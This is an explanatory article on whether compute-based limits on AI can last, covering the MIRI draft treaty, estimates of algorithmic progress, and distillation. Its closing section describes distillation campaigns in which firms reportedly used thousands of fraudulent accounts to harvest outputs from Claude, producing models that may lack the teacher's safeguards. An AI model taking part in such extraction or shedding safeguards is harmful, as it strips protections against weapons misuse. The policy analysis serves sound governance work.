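# Falling compute costs, algorithmic progress and whether limits on AI can be enforced for long

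## What are limits on AI, and why might they not last?

Limits on AI are rules that forbid, cap or slow the building of AI systems that governments consider too dangerous. Most detailed proposals would limit compute, the computation used to train or run an AI model, because it comes from physical chips that inspectors can find and count. But chips get cheaper, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation. A rule that prevents anyone from building a dangerous model this year may not in ten years, and some people doubt that any such rule could last.

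### Compute, training and inference

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Large models take so many that people write the totals in powers of ten. For example, 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as many.

Training builds a model by running through vast amounts of data and gradually adjusting the billions of internal numbers (the weights) that determine how the model behaves. Developers then usually add post-training, further and mostly smaller rounds of training that make the model more useful. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI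 work. The same model can then run on a cluster of only a few GPUs. Even so, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI compute goes to inference, because popular models serve so many people at once.

To stop a training run, a government has to watch a modest number of very large sites. Once the model exists, the government has to watch every small cluster that could run it. It also cannot be sure that all the copies are gone, because verifying that weights have been deleted is, according to Barnett, an unsolved problem. The proposals therefore try to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them.

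### Why compute

AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who holds a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, which makes all of these hard to control. Chips are different, and Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make them governable:

- **Detectability.** A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, and it is difficult to hide such a building.
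- **Excludability.** A seller can refuse to supply a chip, and a state can confiscate one. Nobody can confiscate an idea that has been published.
- **Quantifiability.** A chip has a known speed, so inspectors who know the number of chips and the running time can estimate the total FLOP.
- **Concentrated supply.** A handful of firms dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication and the machines that fabrication requires.

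Compute also strongly affects what a model can do. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, report that the compute behind leading systems grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years, and that performance on the training objective improves predictably as compute rises. But they also note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, outdid humans at that task with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A cap on compute would miss a dangerous specialised model of that size. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), goes further and calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing.

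Governments have used compute thresholds to regulate AI. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The European Union's AI Act places additional requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Crossing either threshold triggers these duties but is not prohibited. Both thresholds apply only to training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing regimes and finds none that imposes obligations on inference.

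### A worked-out regime: the MIRI draft agreement

How long limits can last becomes a pressing question for proposals that would stop AI development. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, published in November 2025. Superintelligence here means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that nobody currently knows how to align such a system, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its makers or humanity intend, and that a misaligned one could well kill everyone. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building superintelligence until the danger has passed.

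The draft contains the following limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; only techniques on an approved list |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of models older than the agreement | Banned |
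| Holding chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity in one cluster | Only in declared, monitored sites |

An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip.

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP of training compute, slightly below the frontier when it was drafted. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the threshold as of mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to run and modify. No treaty can recall them, so the draft is meant only to prevent large amounts of further training. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They limited FLOP instead and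 set the threshold low, partly as a buffer against better algorithms.

The cluster limit is based on how long undeclared chips would take to complete a forbidden training run. Sixteen H100s, working at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Someone with sixteen undeclared chips could therefore complete a small run of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists.

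Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and bring it under monitoring. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them, while governments used inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check that nobody was training a new one. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs. The draft restricts research that would make powerful AI cheaper to train or the rules harder to verify. It provides for sanctions against violators first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

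Two provisions especially affect how long the limits could last. The first allows the limits to change. The coalition's technical body may test models from the monitored band to learn how much capability a given amount of training now produces, and its director can tighten the thresholds immediately if delay would endanger security. But a change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. The second sets no end date for the agreement. The paper suggests lifting the restrictions only under conditions such as years of demonstrated success in alignment research, a consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. According to the paper, this could take decades.

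No government has come close to adopting the draft, and its authors say that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to it. Its dependence on chips is typical of such proposals. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares five plans for a halt, all of which require substantial control over compute. They include a twenty-year ban on superintelligence, a moratorium on making chips, and a system in which states deter each other by threatening sabotage.

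### The durability argument

The case against lasting limits starts from the cost of building a model with some fixed, dangerous level of capability. In year *t* that cost is

cost(*t*) = *F*(*t*) / *p*(*t*)

where *F* is the FLOP needed to reach the capability and *p* is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and better data, makes *F* fall. Improvements in the price-performance of chips make *p* rise. If *F* falls by a factor *a* each year and *p* rises by a factor *b*, the cost falls by a factor of *a* × *b* each year.

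Cheaper chips and better algorithms weaken limits on AI in different ways. Cheaper chips let more people afford an illegal cluster, but they do not change the number of operations in a training run, so they do not bring a dangerous model under a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Better algorithms reduce the operations needed, so a model that once needed a forbidden run may later need only a permitted one, and a hidden cluster that was once too small becomes large enough.

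The argument then runs as follows, with the questions that test each step in italics.

1. **The cost of a dangerous model keeps falling.** Estimates of the yearly fall in *F* alone range from threefold to sixtyfold, and a follower may also save effort by learning from a leader's model. *How fast does the computation needed for a given capability fall? How do distillation and released models spread what the leader has built?* (Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.)
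2. **More actors can therefore afford to build one.** What only a few companies could pay for comes within the budget of small states, then of ordinary firms, and eventually perhaps of individuals. *How widely is the hardware spreading?*
3. **To stop them, governments have to keep tightening the limit.** Scher and colleagues accept this for their own draft: if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold in a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks threefold too. *How long would a fixed limit hold? Could defences make lasting limits unnecessary?*
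4. **Tightening has political or practical bounds.** Watching a few hundred data centres is one thing; watching gaming computers is another, and it may be impossible or intolerable. *How intrusive would monitoring have to become? What happened to earlier controls when the technology became cheaper?*
5. **So the limit eventually fails, unless something changes.** The candidates for that something are a slower fall in costs and a much more capable enforcer. *Can the fall in costs itself be slowed? Must an aligned superintelligence take over the enforcement?*

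The argument's structure is sound, and the MIRI researchers accept much of it. Barnett, who works at the same institute, writes that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible at some point if algorithmic progress continued unabated, for example once a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. It is unclear how soon that would happen. It might take four years or forty, and a limit that holds for forty years could outlast the problem it was meant to manage. The argument also assumes that costs will keep falling until limits can't be enforced, but they may level off before then, even after a decade of decline.

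Heim and colleagues offer a partial answer to the worry about spreading access. Falling costs let more people reach any given capability, but as long as larger training runs produce better models, the most capable models will still come from a few actors with enormous budgets, and governments can regulate those few through their compute. This works well if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, as with a military advantage. It works less well if the danger comes from an absolute level of capability, such as the ability to help design a pandemic virus, because the hundredth actor to reach that level may be as dangerous as the first. It also fits poorly with a ban like the MIRI draft, which would make the big companies stop as well. Their models would stop improving, while the cost of matching and then surpassing them would keep falling for anyone willing to cheat.

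### What people conclude from it

MIRI's researchers conclude that governments should act early and restrict research as well as compute. If limits fail because training gets cheaper, a treaty has to slow the fall in training costs. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and adds that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, so governments that wait for clear evidence might act too late. Slowing this progress would mean restricting science, which Scher and colleagues themselves describe as controversial and normally a bad idea.

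A more modest conclusion is that limits give people time to prepare. On this view, a rule that will fail in, say, ten years can still be worthwhile if people use that time to make progress on alignment or build defences against misuse. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough. Whether it would be depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, and experts disagree widely about that.

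Others argue that if human inspectors are bound to fail eventually, a responsible country or company should win the race to superintelligence, make sure that it is aligned, and use it to enforce the limit on everyone else. Scher and colleagues reject a strategy of this kind, racing ahead while slowing one's opponents, because it depends on solving alignment in a hurry. But they expect that even under the agreement they propose, world leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

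## How fast does the computation needed for a given capability fall?

Suppose a model with some fixed capability takes *C*₀ FLOP to train today, and algorithmic progress makes training *g* times more efficient every year. (This *g* is the yearly factor *a* in the durability argument.) After *t* years, the same capability takes

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, it halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months. That is about seven and a half months if *g* is 3 and about two months if *g* is 60. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 10^24 FLOP in two years if *g* is 3 and about 3 × 10^21 FLOP if *g* is 60, a 400-fold difference.

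Published estimates cover this whole range, and some fall below it. They vary partly because developers often keep their compute figures secret, which makes the estimates noisy, and partly because researchers have measured several different things under the same name.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. If the first company needed 10^25 FLOP, for example, catch-up progress is the difference between that figure and what the follower that uses the least computation needs a year later. Anyone with release dates, test scores and compute estimates can measure this directly.

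Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods would bring to the best models if their compute stayed fixed. Measuring it requires a counterfactual, such as how good a model a company could have trained in 2012 with that year's methods and a vastly larger budget. Nobody carried out that training run, so researchers train models of one design at several small sizes and extrapolate.

The catch-up rate may well be faster than the frontier rate, because followers can distil the leader's model and know in advance that the capability is achievable. If some model already has the capability that a limit on AI forbids, the catch-up rate is the relevant one. The frontier rate is a better guide to a covert project that wants to surpass every existing model, since such a project has nobody to copy.

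### Fitting a trend to past models

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), led by Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho's team used a statistical model to separate the effects of larger scale and better methods on the performance of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.83-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the cumulative gain at 22,000-fold. Image recognition had improved more slowly. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

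The 2024 study's main weakness is that compute and methods improved together over these years, which makes their effects hard to separate. Its statistical model also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Ho has since called this assumption clearly false in a newsletter essay for Epoch AI. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that it could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With updated data, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5× to 64×.

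The study also covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and stops in 2023. Extending it is difficult because benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, wear out within a year or two as models approach full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve σ running from 0 to 100 percent:

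score = σ(*α*(*θ* − *D*))

Here *θ* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* controls how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so the fit can compare models that have few benchmarks in common. The fitted *θ* is 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

They then related capability to training compute *C*:

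*θ* = *k* ln *C* + *q*

The slope *k* measures the benefit of extra compute, and *q* is the quality of a developer's methods and data. If *q* rises by Δ*q* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability *θ* falls by a factor of *g* = e^(Δ*q*/*k*). The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, and it assumes that models of the same generation share a training recipe. The average *k* was 0.168, and *q* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so *g* is e^1.77, or about 6.

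The result is very sensitive to *k* because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 models give a *k* of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20×. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and report an overall range of 1× to 50×. Using the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable raises the central estimate to about 9×. All of these estimates are based on twelve models from one company.

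Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods and data alone would have raised it by about 0.3. If these numbers are roughly right, the best models would have kept improving at about half their actual pace even if a limit had stopped training compute from growing. This assumes that the gains from better methods do not depend on compute, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test.

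### Finding the cheapest model at each level

A simpler method is to choose a capability level, list each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a trend line to those models. Ho and colleagues tried this as a check on their main result and estimated that the compute needed fell by between 2× and 400× a year, with a central estimate of about 10×. They had few data points and trusted these figures less than their main result.

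In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft agreement, mainly estimated the rate by combining Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released between 2023 and 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score thresholds, he fitted a separate trend line to the compute needed to reach it. The median rate of decline was 16× a year. An average weighted by how far he trusted each line was 57×, which he rounds to 60×. Taking earlier studies into account as well, he expects about 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

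The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outperformed the older one with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model is a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, and it costs more to run than the older one.

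Each line is fitted to between two and eight models, and some of the slopes are absurd. For one threshold, the compute needed falls about 30,000× a year. In a more extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 matched Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, about a month after Grok 4's release and with around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. Most of the gap in compute presumably reflects an unusually wasteful training run at xAI.

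One critic suspected that Scher's whole result came from a few wasteful models, and named xAI's earlier Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. This mostly answers the objection for the median, but the average is less secure because two models can change it that much.

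Other objections are harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so later models may look better than they are. Reasoning models also shift work from training to inference, which raises their scores on the index, but the compute estimates leave out this extra inference. Scher replies that inference is usually cheap compared with what a malicious actor can afford, so the important question is whether a model can do a dangerous task at all. This reply seems right for a task that costs a few dollars per attempt, but less so for long research projects that need many models running for weeks.

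Scher and the critic nevertheless made similar forecasts, both well above 3×. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that the smallest training run to match its score a year later would use 20 times less compute. The critic predicted about 13 times less, but added that the index would probably exaggerate the real rate of catch-up.

### What falling prices show

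The price of using models has also fallen quickly. In a separate 2025 paper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year. Some of that came from competition between sellers and from cheaper chips. To remove both effects, they looked only at open-weight models and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3× a year.

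Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a version of this estimate for a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, which works out to about 3.2× a year. He cautions that it comes from a small set of open models over a short period. He pools it with three estimates based on training and arrives at roughly 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×.

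Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the 3× from prices is close to the 2.83× from the 2024 study only by coincidence, because the first figure is about running models and the second is about training them. He attributes most of the fall in inference costs to distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small models that developers distil from them. A company can therefore offer a cheap, capable small model after spending an enormous amount on the large model it was distilled from. A government can use prices to judge how quickly existing capabilities become affordable to use, but prices are weak evidence of how much computation a covert training run would need.

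### Reproducing a decade of progress in the laboratory

The estimates so far infer progress from models that companies happened to build. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They describe each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain *f*(*C*), meaning that a developer who adopts it needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) FLOP to match what the old method achieved with *C* FLOP. An innovation helps small and large developers equally if *f* is the same at every scale, and helps large developers more if *f* grows with *C*.

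They began with a small modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and removed its refinements one at a time. These included its methods for encoding word order, keeping internal signals at a stable size, and adjusting its weights during training. After each removal, they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most refinements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

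Next they compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time and was standard before 2017. The total gain was 7.9×. Multiplying the gains from the separate tests would have given 21.7×, so the innovations partly overlap, and studies that multiply individual gains will overstate the total. Adding published estimates for improvements they did not test, including better datasets, raises the figure to about 76×, which is still about 290 times smaller than the claimed 22,000×.

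To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of small sizes and plotted error against compute. The Transformers' error fell more steeply. They needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach a lenient error target, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. But a Transformer without the later refinements improved with scale almost exactly as the modern one did. The refinements somewhat reduced the compute needed at every size, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale.

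They identified a second innovation of this kind by calculation. Until 2022, an influential rule led developers to spend too much of any increase in compute on bigger models and too little on more data. The correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, matters little for small models and a good deal for large ones. Extrapolating both effects to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the following account:

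| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88 percent of the total. The total works out to 2.1× a year and is a factor of 6.5 below the 2024 estimate. Better data or smaller unmeasured innovations might explain the gap. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, a decade of algorithmic progress may have produced a gain of only about 20×, less than the 32× that hardware would have gained over ten years under Moore's law.

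If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of discoveries came from larger compute budgets. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1× a year, and each increase drew more benefit from the transformer, a design invented in 2017. A developer whose compute budget never grew would have seen much less progress, which matters when estimating the effects of a cap on compute.

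The yearly rate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. As mixture-of-experts Transformers, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text, are made larger over time, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×. A rate measured from the methods of 2012 is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the computation needed to reproduce a 2026 model will fall.

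The study's main weakness is its extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the curves by five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the LSTM slope would change those figures considerably. The study also stops in 2023 and omits post-training. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the experiments did not cover. Gundlach and colleagues agree that several of these are important, but they had set out to explain an earlier period.

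Scale dependence probably doesn't account for all of the 2024 result. The dataset includes models of many sizes from each period. If methods had not improved after 2018, later models would have been no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, and the statistical analysis should in principle have found no progress. But date and compute are closely correlated, which makes the analysis noisy, so it may have failed to separate their effects.

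A later study, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026), avoids extrapolation by looking only at small models. It analyses a public contest to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. The data and the approximate size of the model are fixed, so entrants can win only through better methods. Gundlach estimated the FLOP behind each record with the help of AI models and found that nearly all of the time saved came from using fewer operations. Comparing the results with GPT-2, a 2019 model of similar size, Gundlach estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

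The contest rate of 1.6× is close to the 1.58× that the earlier experiments imply for small models, although the match is partly coincidence. For 2019 to 2023, where the two studies overlap, the experiments predict a gain of 2.85× and the contest rate implies 6.77×. Contestants can find tricks that work only for this target at this size, so 1.6× may be too high for small-scale progress in general. But they cannot improve the data, and better data may be the largest source of progress that the contest leaves out.

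### Is it better algorithms or better data?

If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho points out in the Epoch AI essay that the designs are not different enough to make that believable. He thinks scale dependence explains part of the gap and better training data explains much of the rest, drawing on an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge.

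Early developers trained on raw text from the web. Later developers filter it, adjust the mixture of sources, pay experts to write examples, and generate synthetic data with other models. They spend heavily on this data. Surge AI, one supplier, had revenues of more than $1 billion. Better data, unlike scale dependence, can also explain why capabilities kept rising over a year in which training compute grew little. But Ho isn't sure that the effect is large enough, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress.

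Byrnes goes further in separating the sources of progress. He is a newcomer to the subject by his own account, and his numbers are rough guesses, but the categories are useful:

1. **The core learning algorithm.** Apart from the Transformer itself, he credits improvements since 2018 with less than 10× in total, or about 30 percent a year.
2. **Longer inputs.** Several inventions let models handle much longer texts. He considers them important but cannot put a number on them.
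3. **Fitting the software to the hardware.** Engineers work constantly to keep new chips busy. The gains have a ceiling, because nobody can use more than 100 percent of a chip, and most of them do not reduce the FLOP count.
4. **Data.** This covers expert-written material, synthetic data and distillation.
5. **New kinds of training and use.** Training on human feedback, reasoning and the use of software tools changed what models can do, and Byrnes doubts that a single efficiency figure can capture this.

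Byrnes applies this scheme to nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6× of this, better algorithms 5×, better use of the hardware 2.5× and better data 8×. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations needed, and together they come to 40×, or about 1.7× a year.

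Byrnes's breakdown casts doubt on a widely quoted guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in 2025 that algorithmic progress was running at about 4× a year. Over seven years, that would compound to about 16,000×. Byrnes suspects that Amodei included some engineering work that only kept larger clusters running efficiently, which would count the growth in compute twice. But Amodei may have meant that progress had recently sped up to 4×, as some readers objected. He also knows far more than outsiders about what happens inside a leading company.

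The evidence that better data reduces the compute needed is mixed. DeepMind's Gopher models of 2021 matched two public model families of 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with about a tenth of the compute. A commenter on Byrnes's essay offered this as evidence of algorithmic gains, but no method in the published description obviously explains it. Byrnes points out that DeepMind had about twenty times more text from books. Whatever the cause, such a large gap between developers shows that a single yearly rate can describe the whole field badly.

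Gundlach is more sceptical about data. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the HellaSwag score of the largest GPT-2 with less than a third of the original training tokens (the units into which models divide text) by using a modern educational dataset. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, which is less efficient than training on new text. Allowing for this, Gundlach guesses that improvements in data quality alone gave a gain of 2× to 4×. The educational dataset may also happen to suit HellaSwag. Including both better data and better use of data raises his estimate of the total gain at GPT-2's scale from about 30× to 300×, or 2.2× a year. He finds the case for data more convincing for specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

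Anyone can copy a published algorithm or a public dataset, but a private dataset written by experts helps only those who can buy or steal it. An estimate based on the most advanced companies may therefore overstate what an isolated covert project could do with the same compute.

### Choosing a rate

Post-training is the largest gap in this research. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from this stage. Few developers publish how much compute it takes, so nobody has a reliable trend for it. The first reasoning models alone improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a 10× increase in pre-training compute would have, although they cost more to run.

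Mainly for this reason, 3× a year is probably too slow for a follower trying to match a recent model. The 60× figure is probably too fast, because it relies most heavily on benchmark scores and noisy compute estimates. Ho's best guess, after allowing for post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. That is a reasonable central estimate of how fast the compute needed by a well-informed developer to catch up falls, but it is a judgement and could easily be several times too high or too low. The much lower rates from small experiments are more relevant to people who can only do small training runs. None of the estimates uses data from a period when governments had frozen compute budgets.

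| Yearly factor *g* | Halving time | Source | What it measures | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 18 months | Gundlach | Better methods for small models, with data and model size fixed | Progress within small training runs |
| 2.1× | 11 months | Gundlach and colleagues | Better methods as budgets grew, 2012–2023 | Explaining past progress |
| 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) | 9 months | Tadepalli | A pool of inference and training estimates | A cautious general estimate |
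| 2.8× (1.5× to 64×) | 8 months | Ho's 2024 study | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | The slow case for catch-up |
| About 3× | 7.5 months | Gundlach's study of inference prices | The cost of running open-weight models | How fast existing capabilities become cheap to use |
| 6× (1× to 50×) | 4.6 months | Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given benchmark capability | Progress at the frontier |
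| 10× (2× to 50×) | 3.6 months | Ho's essay for Epoch AI | A best guess that includes post-training | The central case for catch-up |
| 16× to 60× | 3 to 2 months | Scher, for MIRI | The cheapest model to match an existing score, 2023–2025 | The fast case for catch-up |

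## How do distillation and released models spread what the leader has built?

Followers can distil a leader's model if the leader sells access to it, or download it if the leader has published the weights. Either way, they get a capability without paying what it cost to develop. Most of the evidence concerns Chinese companies that have much less compute than the American companies they follow.

### How distillation works

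A developer who wants to distil a model starts with a student, usually a model that already has a broad grounding in language and facts. The developer writes many prompts covering the skills the student lacks, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and collects the answers. After removing duplicates and obvious errors, the developer trains the student to reproduce the rest. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

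loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable, because the worked steps show the student a method it can use on other problems.

The next stage, a form of reinforcement learning (RL), can do without the teacher. The student attempts problems that a computer can check, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that this works better after imitation because a student that can already solve some of the problems has more successes to learn from. The teacher can still help by grading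 work that no simple test covers, such as converting a large program into another programming language.

Distillation takes a follower less compute than finding solutions itself, because the leader has already done the search. A model that solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts must generate about a thousand solutions to learn from one success. A teacher that succeeds half the time provides a correct solution in about two attempts, and it runs on the leader's chips. The saving can be large because American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

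But the follower still needs a capable student model, and someone must pay to pre-train it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the result depends partly on how many answers the follower can obtain and how much compute it has for training. A student much smaller than its teacher also gains less.

Distillation doesn't give the follower the teacher's weights, design or training data. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) notes that the memo also says the resulting models do not match the original's full performance. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicitly distilled models are also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards against uses such as weapons development, although Anthropic, which makes the Claude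 models, offers no test results for this.

### How much does a student learn?

Early experiments were discouraging. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2024 conference paper, reports the effect of increasing the imitation data for a 13-billion-parameter model from 25 million to 150 million tokens. The student mostly learned the teacher's style, and its scores on standard tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics barely changed.

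DeepSeek had much more success with R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. It trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, Hindustan Times reports. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that R1's own set of training examples contained 6.4 billion tokens, about forty times the amount of text in the earlier experiments. These examples included reasoning. Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a developer can easily check answers and discard wrong ones.

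This kind of training needs very little compute. A training run takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through 6.4 billion tokens with a model of 70 billion parameters takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (6.4 × 10^9) ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP

Distillation on the scale of the R1 experiments takes well under 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval, and an unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could complete the run in about two days. A compute limit at that level would hardly restrict it. The limit would have to work by preventing anyone from building a dangerous teacher model.

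Since then, if American companies are right, followers have distilled on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly targeted Claude's coding, reasoning and use of software tools, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

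Anthropic's next report, in September, said that five Chinese firms had collected over 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million exchanges, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. The Chinese government has publicly rejected the allegations, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes. Anthropic's attributions rest largely on its own account data, and it competes with the companies it accuses, but OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity.

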